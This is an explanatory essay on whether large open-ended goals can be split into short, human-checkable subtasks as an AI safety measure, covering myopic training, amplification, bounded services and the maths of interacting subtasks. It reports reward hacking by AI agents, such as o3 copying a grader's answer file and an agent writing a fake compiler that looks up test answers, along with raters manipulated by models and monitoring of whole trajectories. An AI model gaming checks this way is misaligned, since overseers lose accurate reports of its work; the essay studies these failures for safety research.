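# Whether complex open-ended objectives can be split into short-sighted subtasks

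## Why one would split a large goal into short subtasks

Task decomposition is a proposal in AI safety to divide the work towards a large, long-term goal into many short pieces that a person can judge, instead of having one AI system pursue the goal as a whole. Its defenders want the benefits of achieving the large goal without a machine that plans far ahead in ways nobody can follow. Some versions keep a single system on the whole job but score each of its actions separately, ignoring the rewards from later actions. Others split the problem itself and give the parts to separate workers, either people or copies of an AI model, who don't need to see the rest.

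### A goal nobody can score directly

Suppose a city has two designs for a public transit system and wants an AI system to help it choose. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use this case in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to show the limits of the usual training methods. Developers could train the system to imitate human planners, but human judgments may be far from the best available. They could also train it to predict how transit systems fare over the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

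The underlying difficulty is the lack of a training signal, a way to tell a system how well it is doing. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the right answer when the task is labelling photographs. Neither method works for tasks that no single person can perform or judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the security of a large computer network as an example.

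In practice, developers use a proxy, a measure that they can take soon and that tends to move with what they care about. For transit, an obvious proxy is rider satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues discuss user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, and warn that a system that optimizes hard for ratings may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into rating it well. The same warning applies to transit. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, strong enough optimization turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

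Chatbots already show the same substitution. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and human well-being, points out that effects on well-being appear late and are hard to observe at scale, so training relies on signals available at every turn, such as engagement or apparent helpfulness. Rewarding these signals favours being agreeable and keeping the conversation going, even when a good friend would suggest stopping.

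### Reward, policy, step and horizon

Most of the proposals concern reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system acts, receives numerical scores called rewards, and changes so as to score higher. A step is one action, such as a turn of a dialogue or a request to a website, and ends when a reward or some other response comes back. Training changes the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The overseer is the person, sometimes with AI helpers, who judges the work.

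Ordinary reinforcement learning does not score an action by its own reward alone. It adds the rewards that the action makes possible later, usually with some discount for delay:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later rewards. The horizon is how many steps ahead this sum includes.

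A longer horizon can make a flaw in the reward worth exploiting, as a made-up example shows. A system plans bus routes, and its reward at each step comes from a survey of riders. Honest improvements earn 1 point per step. The system could instead spend one step rewording the survey so that riders can hardly complain, which earns 0 points at that step and 3 at every later one. With a horizon of one step, the system does better by making honest improvements, which earn 1 point rather than 0. If the horizon is three steps and there is no discount, rewording the survey earns 6 points and honest work earns 3. The horizon is the only difference between the two cases, since the survey and the rewards at each step are the same.

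But the same arithmetic also rules out good investments. With a horizon of one, the zero-point step would count as a waste even if the system used it to measure where people actually travel. Myopic training, in which only the immediate feedback counts, therefore needs foresight from somewhere else. The usual proposal is to get it from the overseer, who can give an action a high score, called approval, because it looks useful for the larger goal.

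### Why long plans are hard to oversee

Rewording the survey is an example of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, uses the term for high reward that an agent earns in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The worry predates language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated accidents caused by giving a system the wrong objective function as a separate category.

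Some reward hacks need no plan. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply, which Farquhar and colleagues class as single-step reward hacking. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In the survey example, the rewording earns reward only because later steps collect the points. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect, because there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can disable the check on a later one. A long plan can also lead to situations no one has encountered before, where people have no intuition about what a given action will do.

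Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the Go program that played the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, then recognised it as brilliant after the game. Such moves are harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a proxy for the goal, a strategy that baffles the overseer may be equally brilliant, or it may score well on the proxy without serving the goal. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably tell which. They compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area under a spotlight, and cite AlphaGo as evidence that reinforcement learning will not stay inside it.

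Reward hacking by current agents is often far less subtle. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) asked models to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log file, which takes roughly eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them out in two calls. Across 13 models, most of them now well behind the frontier, the share of runs that contained an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Rates generally rose when Thaman chained tasks so that each needed the output of the one before, but this trend is based on only five chains of each length per model.

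*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of length in software. It gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a user would encounter them. The gap between the two pass rates never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on programs above 25,000 lines, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The fit is loose (an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be perfect), and the gap combines two different kinds of failure. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Others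 built features that worked separately but failed in combination, which may just be bad engineering.

An opportunity to hack a task also does not guarantee that the hack will succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software jobs that run for hours, recorded at least one attempted hack on 15 of its 20 audited tasks, but none of the attempts earned any reward. They used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs, and some took more than 30 steps.

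Reward hacking also varies widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Supporters of ordinary long-horizon training could fairly take the low figure as a sign that better training fixes the problem, but it includes only hacks that graders know how to recognise, and decomposition is meant to address the ones they would miss. All of these benchmarks vary or lengthen the task without changing the training horizon, so they support the claim that long tasks give more room for hacking but don't test whether a shorter training horizon would prevent it.

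### The hope, and where it came from

If each subtask is short and a person can judge the result, no worker needs a long-term goal of its own. A worker scored only on its estimate of one rail line's construction cost gains nothing from what happens to the city afterwards. The project's long-term goals stay with the people who set the subtasks and judge the answers.

The case for splitting a large goal into short subtasks rests on two assumptions, both stated in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the DeepMind paper. The first is that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences of them. The second is that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones, since designers can make each step small enough to limit the harm it does. The post adds that rewarding outcomes over a long period strengthens the incentive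 to pursue instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources or influence, that help with almost any aim. A system that hacks a single step is more likely to end up merely useless.

The idea is older than the language models it is now applied to. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over, instead of pursuing a goal directly. Two related proposals came out of OpenAI in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who would follow a single line of argument through a question too complicated to judge whole. In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed the same year, a person hands subquestions to copies of an AI system, and the system is then trained on the combined answers. Farquhar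 and colleagues tested the short-horizon version on language models in 2025. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the reward for the current step only and relied on approval to account for later consequences. They trace this use of approval as a training target to Christiano's 2014 proposal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) begins to replace the ideal overseer in one of their experiments with imperfect, learned ones.

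### Capability, intent and safety

People debating these proposals often conflate three questions: whether workers can do the job in pieces (capability), whether the assembled result still serves the original aim (intent), and whether the pieces are safer than one long-horizon agent (safety). The answers can differ, since a system that never plans may be safe but useless.

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, uses a thought experiment to explore what delegation could achieve. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the 10,000 assistants in the bottom layer alone supply 2,500 hours of work. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach. The amount of labour may not be the bottleneck, because someone who has never encountered supersymmetry,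 an idea from particle physics, may be unable in 15 minutes even to pose the right subquestions about it.

In OpenAI's account of amplification, a person who sees one piece of the task must be able to name its smaller parts and do the smallest ones unaided. OpenAI's example is defending a network, which splits into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how those attacks might interact. Whoever takes on the third subtask needs to know about the other two, so it still contains some of the original problem. How much it contains depends on how far the choice made in one subtask affects the best choice in another.

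Splitting a goal among several workers can defeat the user's intentions even when every worker succeeds. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, describes the alignment problem as creating agents that behave as their users intend. For example, one worker might find the cheapest route for a tram line and another forecast which stops will attract the most riders, without either knowing that the council wanted the line chiefly so that a poor district could reach the hospital. Both answers may be correct, and the tram may still miss the district. Christiano and colleagues accept that somebody must make value judgments when combining the answers, such as which risks the city should accept. Whoever splits the goal and combines the answers therefore has a large responsibility, since the original aim may not be recorded anywhere else.

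Even defenders of short-sighted training claim less for its safety than one might hope. It does not prevent single-step hacks, because training still rewards a system for making its current action look as good as possible to the overseer. It does not guarantee safety over many steps either. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the path to a disastrous multi-step hack might also be the one that looks best to people at every step. The method also rules out some good strategies, since a system that learns only strategies its overseer can follow will not learn the equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move.

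An episode at OpenAI in 2026 offers evidence both for and against splitting large goals into short subtasks. The company had used a long-running model internally on open-ended problems, including mathematical work that led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model's persistence also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and that the company paused access after failures that its existing tests had not captured. Decomposition would replace this kind of agent, which failed in roughly the way critics of such agents predict. But the changes OpenAI made before restoring limited access included monitoring whole trajectories, meaning all of a model's actions from start to finish. If overseers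 need to see the whole trajectory to notice trouble, they could also miss it when approving short subtasks one at a time.

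## How bounded tasks differ from open-ended objectives

A city council that wants better public transport can ask an engineer to estimate the cost of one rail line, and the engineer needs to know little about the rest of the plan. The estimate is a bounded task, meaning that its inputs, end point and test of success can be stated before work starts. Better public transport is an open-ended objective, because the council must work out the means, the end point or the test of success after work has started.

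Four questions separate the two:

1. Can someone check the result without judging the larger project?
2. Is the context that a good result depends on known in advance?
3. Does the work have a stopping point?
4. Does the task stay the same as people learn more?

The answer to all four questions is yes, or close to it, for the cost estimate. A second engineer can check the figures against the route and recent prices without having an opinion about transport policy, and the job ends when the estimate is delivered. For better public transport, all four answers are no. Riders and taxpayers will judge it differently, nobody knows at the start which facts will matter, and a city never finishes providing transport. A survey might even show that a poor district needs its own clinic more than a tram to the hospital, which would change what the council is trying to do.

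| Work | Checkable without judging the whole? | Context known in advance? | Stopping point? | Task stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a manual | Yes: a bilingual reader can compare the two texts | Mostly: the text, a glossary, the intended readers | Yes: the last page | Mostly |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes: a program can check a formal proof | Yes for checking a proof, no for finding one | Yes: a valid proof, if one turns up | Yes |
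| Writing a novel | No: a chapter's worth depends on the book | No | Only when the writer or publisher decides | No |
| Running a company | In part: accounts show profit, not whether a decision was wise | No | No | No |
| Improving public health | In part: death rates are measurable, their causes and priorities are disputed | No | No | No |

The manual and the theorem are bounded tasks and the other three are open-ended objectives, but the difference is one of degree. Even the manual isn't fully specified, because a translator who finds an ambiguous safety warning has to ask the manufacturer what it means. A company has some very good measures of success, such as profit, but a manager can raise this quarter's profit by cutting the research that the next decade's products depend on.

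### Hard problems with easy checks

The questions about checking, context and change draw on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six features of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that test. The solver can represent the start, the goal and everything in between in a problem space, which is the set of situations the solver can consider. The solver can also represent the moves between situations, and any knowledge gained while solving the problem. If the problem involves acting in the world, the solver's model predicts the effects accurately. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features.

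Simon argued that proving a theorem in formal logic is not a bounded task for many solvers, even though a mechanical checker can test any proof. Someone stuck on a proof may borrow an analogy from a different theorem or reason about the logic from outside it, and nobody can list such resources beforehand. In his view, ingenuity generally means leaving the original problem space.

Searching for a proof is open-ended, but checking one is a bounded task, and an overseer only needs to do the check. A proof that passes is valid no matter how it was found. The main remaining risk is a mistake in the theorem's statement, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

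Difficulty is different from open-endedness. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and it went unsolved for some eighty years, although mathematicians knew all along what a disproof would have to show. Keeping a small garden pleasant takes no unusual ability, but the work never ends and there is no agreed test of success.

### Well structured in the small

Simon did not think ill-structured problems were beyond machines. He thought people solve them by repeatedly turning part of the problem into a well-structured one. Choosing a single chess move can be a well-structured problem if the player settles for maximizing a formula that scores positions. A whole game is ill structured because moves can't be taken back and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem the player has to solve.

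Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few needs and a budget. At this stage there is no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible materials or shapes. The architect breaks "house" into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect gets to the heating, he recalls that the system should keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, which is a problem an engineer can solve. Simon called such work well structured in the small but ill structured in the large.

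Organizations do the same on a bigger scale. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and specialists in engineering, ordnance, torpedoes and signalling then joined one after another. About fourteen departments helped settle the details. Each group had a fairly well-structured job, even though the ship's design as a whole met none of Simon's six criteria.

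This is decent evidence that competent people already pursue open-ended objectives through bounded tasks, but something has to produce those tasks. In Simon's model, a problem solver alternates with a "noticing and evoking" mechanism that brings up new requirements, such as the house's heating, from memory or from the world. A worker who sees only the heating problem can't bring up requirements for the rest of the house or notice interactions between its parts, such as a heating duct that needs the space meant for a staircase. If AI systems take over the bounded tasks, somebody still has to notice these requirements and interactions.

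Simon faced the objection that the real problem solving happens while someone is giving a problem its structure. He and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first of several similar problems would be hard, since the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring. The reply works better for repeated work, such as a translation agency translating a hundred manuals, than for a one-off project, such as a city building its only metro.

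### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber were less hopeful. They called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If poverty is defined as low income, its cause may be the regional economy or workers' lack of skills, and a planner who blames skills has turned the problem into one about schools. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Each one is essentially unique, which makes it less likely that a structure used for one problem can be reused for another.

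Simon disagrees with Rittel and Webber about what makes a problem open-ended. Simon suggested that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge is relevant to them. If so, a system that knows more and searches faster should keep turning open-ended work into bounded work. Rittel and Webber attributed the difficulty partly to values. They argued that in a society whose members want different things, there is no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be correct or false in the way an equation can.

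For public health, both are partly right. A better forecast of how many lives a vaccination campaign would save reduces the part of the problem that comes from ignorance, but a health ministry must still decide how to weigh young children against the old. Rittel and Webber allowed that one can speak of an optimal solution after imposing severe qualifications, and a ministry could impose them by asking for the cheapest way to halve measles deaths within two years. That is close to a bounded task, but the ministry made the contested choice when it chose measles, and no one working on the task will reopen it.

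### Breadth from many narrow services

Some researchers think bounded tasks are enough to get nearly everything people want from advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls his version of this view Comprehensive AI Services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

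The argument, which Drexler also laid out for a workshop in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), starts from the premise that the research and development that produces AI systems is itself a set of tasks. As AI systems take over those tasks, developers can produce new systems faster, including systems for jobs that no existing one can do. Eventually the collection of systems could supply any service on request. Because the collection as a whole is general and can grow, no single system needs to be good at everything or to pursue a goal beyond its own task. A single general-purpose agent would then add danger but little ability.

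Drexler applies this to engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns sketches and wishes into an informal description. The next turns the description into technical specifications, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Useful designs go into a library. None of these components has the job of improving itself or steering the world towards some state. Working on anything outside its task would make a component less efficient, and development would tend to remove that inefficiency. A service also doesn't need a formal definition of success. Nobody has one for good translation, but Drexler treats translation as a clear case of a safe service that could become superhuman.

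Curing cancer is a harder test. Drexler quotes a warning by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that a superintelligent system given only this goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody does biomedical research as one task. Some people develop techniques, some run experiments or model cells, and others allocate money, while physicians, regulators and legislatures work outside these groups. AI systems could take on these roles separately, with human oversight where law and ethics already require it, and nobody would have to define human welfare for a machine.

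Two roles on that list, allocating resources and managing projects, fail the four tests. Which experiment deserves next year's money depends on what this year's experiments find and on whose illness matters most. Drexler acknowledges this, and wants AI systems to describe research proposals by their likely human consequences and to use predictions of human approval to direct people's limited attention. So his scheme depends on human institutions for the open-ended part, and he makes a good case only that the technical work around it can be bounded. He also concedes that effective oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, since systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm.

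### One powerful system with limited tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to bounded tasks from a more pessimistic position. He assumed that someone would build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) and asked what it could safely do. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, describes a system that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort, instead of pursuing long-term goals on its own. Such a system can ask its users questions during a task, and they need to describe only the task, not everything that people value. Even so, the article describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

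Limited goals are harder to write than they look. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility (a numerical score for outcomes) of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This seems to have a stopping point, because no outcome scores above 1. But a broomstick that maximizes expected utility is maximizing the probability p that the cauldron is full, since

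expected utility = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Once the cauldron looks full, the probability p that it is full might be 0.99, because the broomstick's camera could be faulty. Another bucket might raise p to 0.995, and another to 0.997. Because p never reaches 1, more water always scores slightly better, so the broomstick keeps pouring and the workshop floods.

The proposed repair is to have the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success and then stop. This gives it a real stopping point, but it could still accept a plan that floods the workshop, so the order also needs a limit on side effects. Every process inside the system must be bounded too. Otherwise, a task with a clear end on paper can still be open-ended in practice, because one of those processes may go on reducing memory use as much as it can.

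Limiting the system's abilities might help, because filling a cauldron doesn't require exceptional intelligence. Yudkowsky (2017) describes two obstacles in *Limited AGI*. First, more ability helps with almost any task, so designers would have to suppress the system's drive to acquire it, and do so in many places. Second, a system can often derive a forbidden skill from more general ones.

In the discussion attached to Arbital's article on task-directed systems, Paul Christiano objected that such a system burdens people by needing their involvement in every medium-term or long-term decision. If people need AI advice to decide, and that advice raises further decisions for them, the work can grow exponentially. When each decision raises three more, one decision leads to 120 others within four levels. Christiano preferred a system that usually predicts what its users would say and asks them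 only occasionally. He expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless, since a system doesn't need a subtle grasp of people's values to predict that they would object to being killed.

Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that a strong search for plans people would approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them, even if every prediction is correct. He thought it was plausibly much easier to get a cautious system to make a burrito than to get one to predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. They disagreed about whether predicted approval can stand in for people's long-term judgment, and neither could settle the question by argument. Limited orders avoid the risk only because people have to keep giving them.

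### Tools, agents and competition

Even if bounded systems are safer, developers may not stick to them. The best-known form of this worry is about "tool AI", an idea Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought most software could stop at displaying a result, and that even very advanced AI could be built this way, which would make it far safer.

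The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks that such restraint won't last, partly for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, if human review takes a fraction h of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop contributing anything useful. Gwern recounts how grandmasters working with chess programs went from choosing most of the moves, to picking among the program's suggestions, to losing games by clicking on the wrong move.

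The other part of the argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next or how long to think will learn more than one that only works with what it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always decline to act. A blog post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool would recommend. If someone asks a tool for the best plan using all available resources, those resources include the tool itself, and the best plan may well be to let it act.

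Drexler's reply about speed is reasonable. He accepts that missile defence and high-frequency trading push towards direct AI control, but argues that strategy usually leaves time to think, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also explains how to stop an adviser from manipulating its client. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 if followed, with a 30% chance that the client agrees, and plan B would be worth 6, with a 90% chance. An adviser rewarded for results will recommend B, because its expected value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3 for A. It also gains from anything that makes the client easier to persuade. An adviser scored on how well a plan would work if followed will recommend A and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler admits that competition may favour the more seductive adviser anyway.

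Gwern's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act and a horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile, which is a weakness when the proof is applied to short-sighted training. Many of Gwern's technical examples, such as choosing the next data point, are also small decisions inside a bounded task, and a system can make them well without any long-term goal. The chess example, in which people became useless at choosing moves, applies less to open-ended objectives because chess has a fixed test of winning. In public health, people are needed to decide what counts as success.

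The two distinctions are also independent. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who carries out the action, while boundedness depends on the goal. For example, an agent can book one train ticket, and a tool can recommend a country's health policy. Gwern's commercial prediction has mostly been right, since leading models in 2026 work as agents that use tools and run for long periods on their own. This defeats the plan of limiting AI to giving advice, but it doesn't settle whether developers could keep giving those agents bounded work.

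### What the models of late 2026 can do

Current models are very good at some bounded tasks, especially in software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. (This is separate from the horizon in training.) Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

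Results are weaker on work that resembles an ordinary office job. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models must gather the context themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

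These results don't show that models can do bounded tasks but not open-ended ones, because the standards differ. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate, while Epoch grades a whole piece of work against what it expects from staff, which would be a demanding standard for bounded work too. Scores on open-ended work are also rising. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported 65% for the leading models, so Fable gained 17 points in one release if the two rounds are comparable. Kinniment and colleagues likewise found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

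Training probably explains part of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill defined or slow to confirm. The gap may reflect what developers have been able to reward more than any fixed limit of the models. Nobody in these tests divided an open-ended objective into bounded tasks to see whether that would close the gap.

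Two of METR's tasks come closer to the work that decomposition would require. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Designing an evaluation means writing a test of success where none exists yet, which is a large part of turning an open-ended objective into bounded tasks. On this evidence, the models of late 2026 could do many parts of a large project, but people would still have to choose the parts and judge the ones that no program can check.

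## When a goal can be split without loss

Suppose one worker chooses the design of a city's bus shelters and another chooses the software for its ticket machines. Call the first choice a and the second b. If the worth of a shelter doesn't depend on the ticket software, the total value u of the two choices is a sum:

u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

Here f is the value of the shelters and g is the value of the software. The first worker picks the design with the highest f, and the second picks the software with the highest g. No other pair of choices can beat theirs, because a different design can't raise f and different software can't raise g. Neither worker needs to know about the other. This kind of value is called additive, and it is the ideal case for splitting a goal.

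Splitting a goal can also greatly shorten the search for a good answer. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, averaging about 50 tries per dial and 500 in all.

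The safe's value isn't additive, since it stays locked whether nine dials are correct or none are. The clicks help because they give each dial its own score, and the best-scoring settings together open the safe. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a paper on teams of learning agents, uses this as its general condition for splitting a joint task. Each worker must have a separate score, and the choices that score best individually must together make the best joint choice. Additive value is sufficient to meet this condition but not necessary.

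When a single decision has one best combination of workers' choices, it is always possible to score each worker separately so that their highest-scoring choices produce that combination. One way is to give each worker 1 point for choosing their part of it and 0 for anything else. But only someone who already knew the best combination could write those scores, so the practical difficulty is finding good scores without first solving the whole problem.

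### Small interactions cost little

Most real choices interact at least slightly. A shelter with a power supply might allow a better ticket machine, for example. Add a term h for the interaction:

u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b)

Suppose h always lies between −e and e. The workers ignore it and choose p and q, the best options by f and g alone. If the best pair is really r and s, then:

u(r, s) ≤ f(r) + g(s) + e, because h is at most e

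≤ f(p) + g(q) + e, because p and q are the best by f and g

≤ u(p, q) + 2e, because h is at least −e

So the workers lose at most 2e by working separately. If their choices are worth about 100 together and the interaction never adds or removes more than 1, they lose at most 2.

The bound gets worse as the number of subtasks grows. Among 100 workers there are 4,950 pairs, and if each pair can interact by up to e, the worst possible loss is 9,900e. Many of those interactions would probably be zero or cancel out, but cutting a project into smaller pieces can make a negligible interaction serious.

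The direction of an interaction matters as well as its size. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) studies treatments that combine several drugs. Suppose each of two drugs is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 2 + β, where β is the interaction. Two doctors who each judge one drug separately will prescribe both. If β is 4, ignoring the interaction does no harm, even though it is larger than the effect of either drug, because both drugs are still the right choice. If β is −3, the pair is worth −1 and the patient would have done better with either drug alone. The doctors choose correctly whenever β is at least −1, and Tang and colleagues found the same threshold for a learning system that fits a separate score to each choice. They advise against such a system when, for instance, two drugs each raise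 blood pressure but lower it in combination. Many drug interactions are already known, so a designer can add them to the scores.

Ignoring an interaction can even improve results when data is scarce. Tang and colleagues simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and three treatments that a doctor could give or withhold. Two of the treatments affected blood pressure, so their effects weren't independent. A system that added up a separate score for each treatment still did better than one that scored all eight combinations when trained on fewer than about 5,000 simulated patients. With enough additional data, the system that scored combinations did better, because more data reduces random error but not the error from leaving out an interaction. Feedback on large projects is usually scarce, which is an argument for splitting them even when the split is imperfect. *An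 Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) also treats adding separate scores as a reasonable approximation when dependence is weak, but warns that true independence may be rare.

### Two timetables

An interaction does the most damage when two changes are costly separately and valuable together. Suppose one worker sets a city's train timetable and another sets its bus timetable. Each can keep the present timetable (0) or change it (1). A change costs 1, and if both change, the trains and buses connect, which is worth 3. With a for the trains and b for the buses:

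u = 3ab − a − b

| | Buses stay | Buses change |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stay | 0 | −1 |
| Trains change | −1 | 1 |

A worker who assumes that the other will stay put expects 0 from staying and −1 from changing, so they stay. Both workers reason this way, so the city gets 0 when it could have had 1. Neither has made a mistake about their own timetable, and being better at writing timetables wouldn't help.

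Different expectations about each other would help the planners. If the train planner thinks the buses will change with probability p, changing the trains adds 3p − 1 to the expected value, which is positive when p is above one third. But if one planner makes a change because they wrongly expect the other to do the same, the city ends up with −1.

A coordinator can fix the split by telling both workers to change. She could also let them choose and credit each with half the connection's value for changing, so that a change scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Either way, she has to know that the two changes interact and roughly how much the connection is worth. If it were worth 1.5 instead of 3, changing both timetables would score 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, worse than leaving them alone. She also has to know which timetables to consider together, since 20 timetables that can each stay or change have 1,048,576 possible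 combinations.

The same problem occurs in learning systems. Son and colleagues built a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. Their shared reward is 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. One existing training method required the value of each pair of choices to be the sum of the agents' separate scores. Another allowed more complicated formulas, provided that the joint value never fell when an agent's own score rose. Agents trained with either method received 0, even though training covered every pair of choices. Son and colleagues' method learned the joint values centrally and fitted the separate scores to them. Its agents received 8, with each using only its own scores to choose.

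Similar behaviour appeared in a simulated hunt. A team of predators earned a reward of 1 when at least two caught the prey together and paid a penalty when one caught it alone. With a small penalty, agents learned to hunt successfully under all the methods. With four predators and a larger penalty, agents using the two older methods learned to run away from the prey. These games are tiny and the two older methods date from 2018, but the agents had the same problem as the timetable planners. Acting alone led to a bad result, and their separate scores couldn't represent the value of acting together.

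### Nearly separate parts

Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts but weak between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

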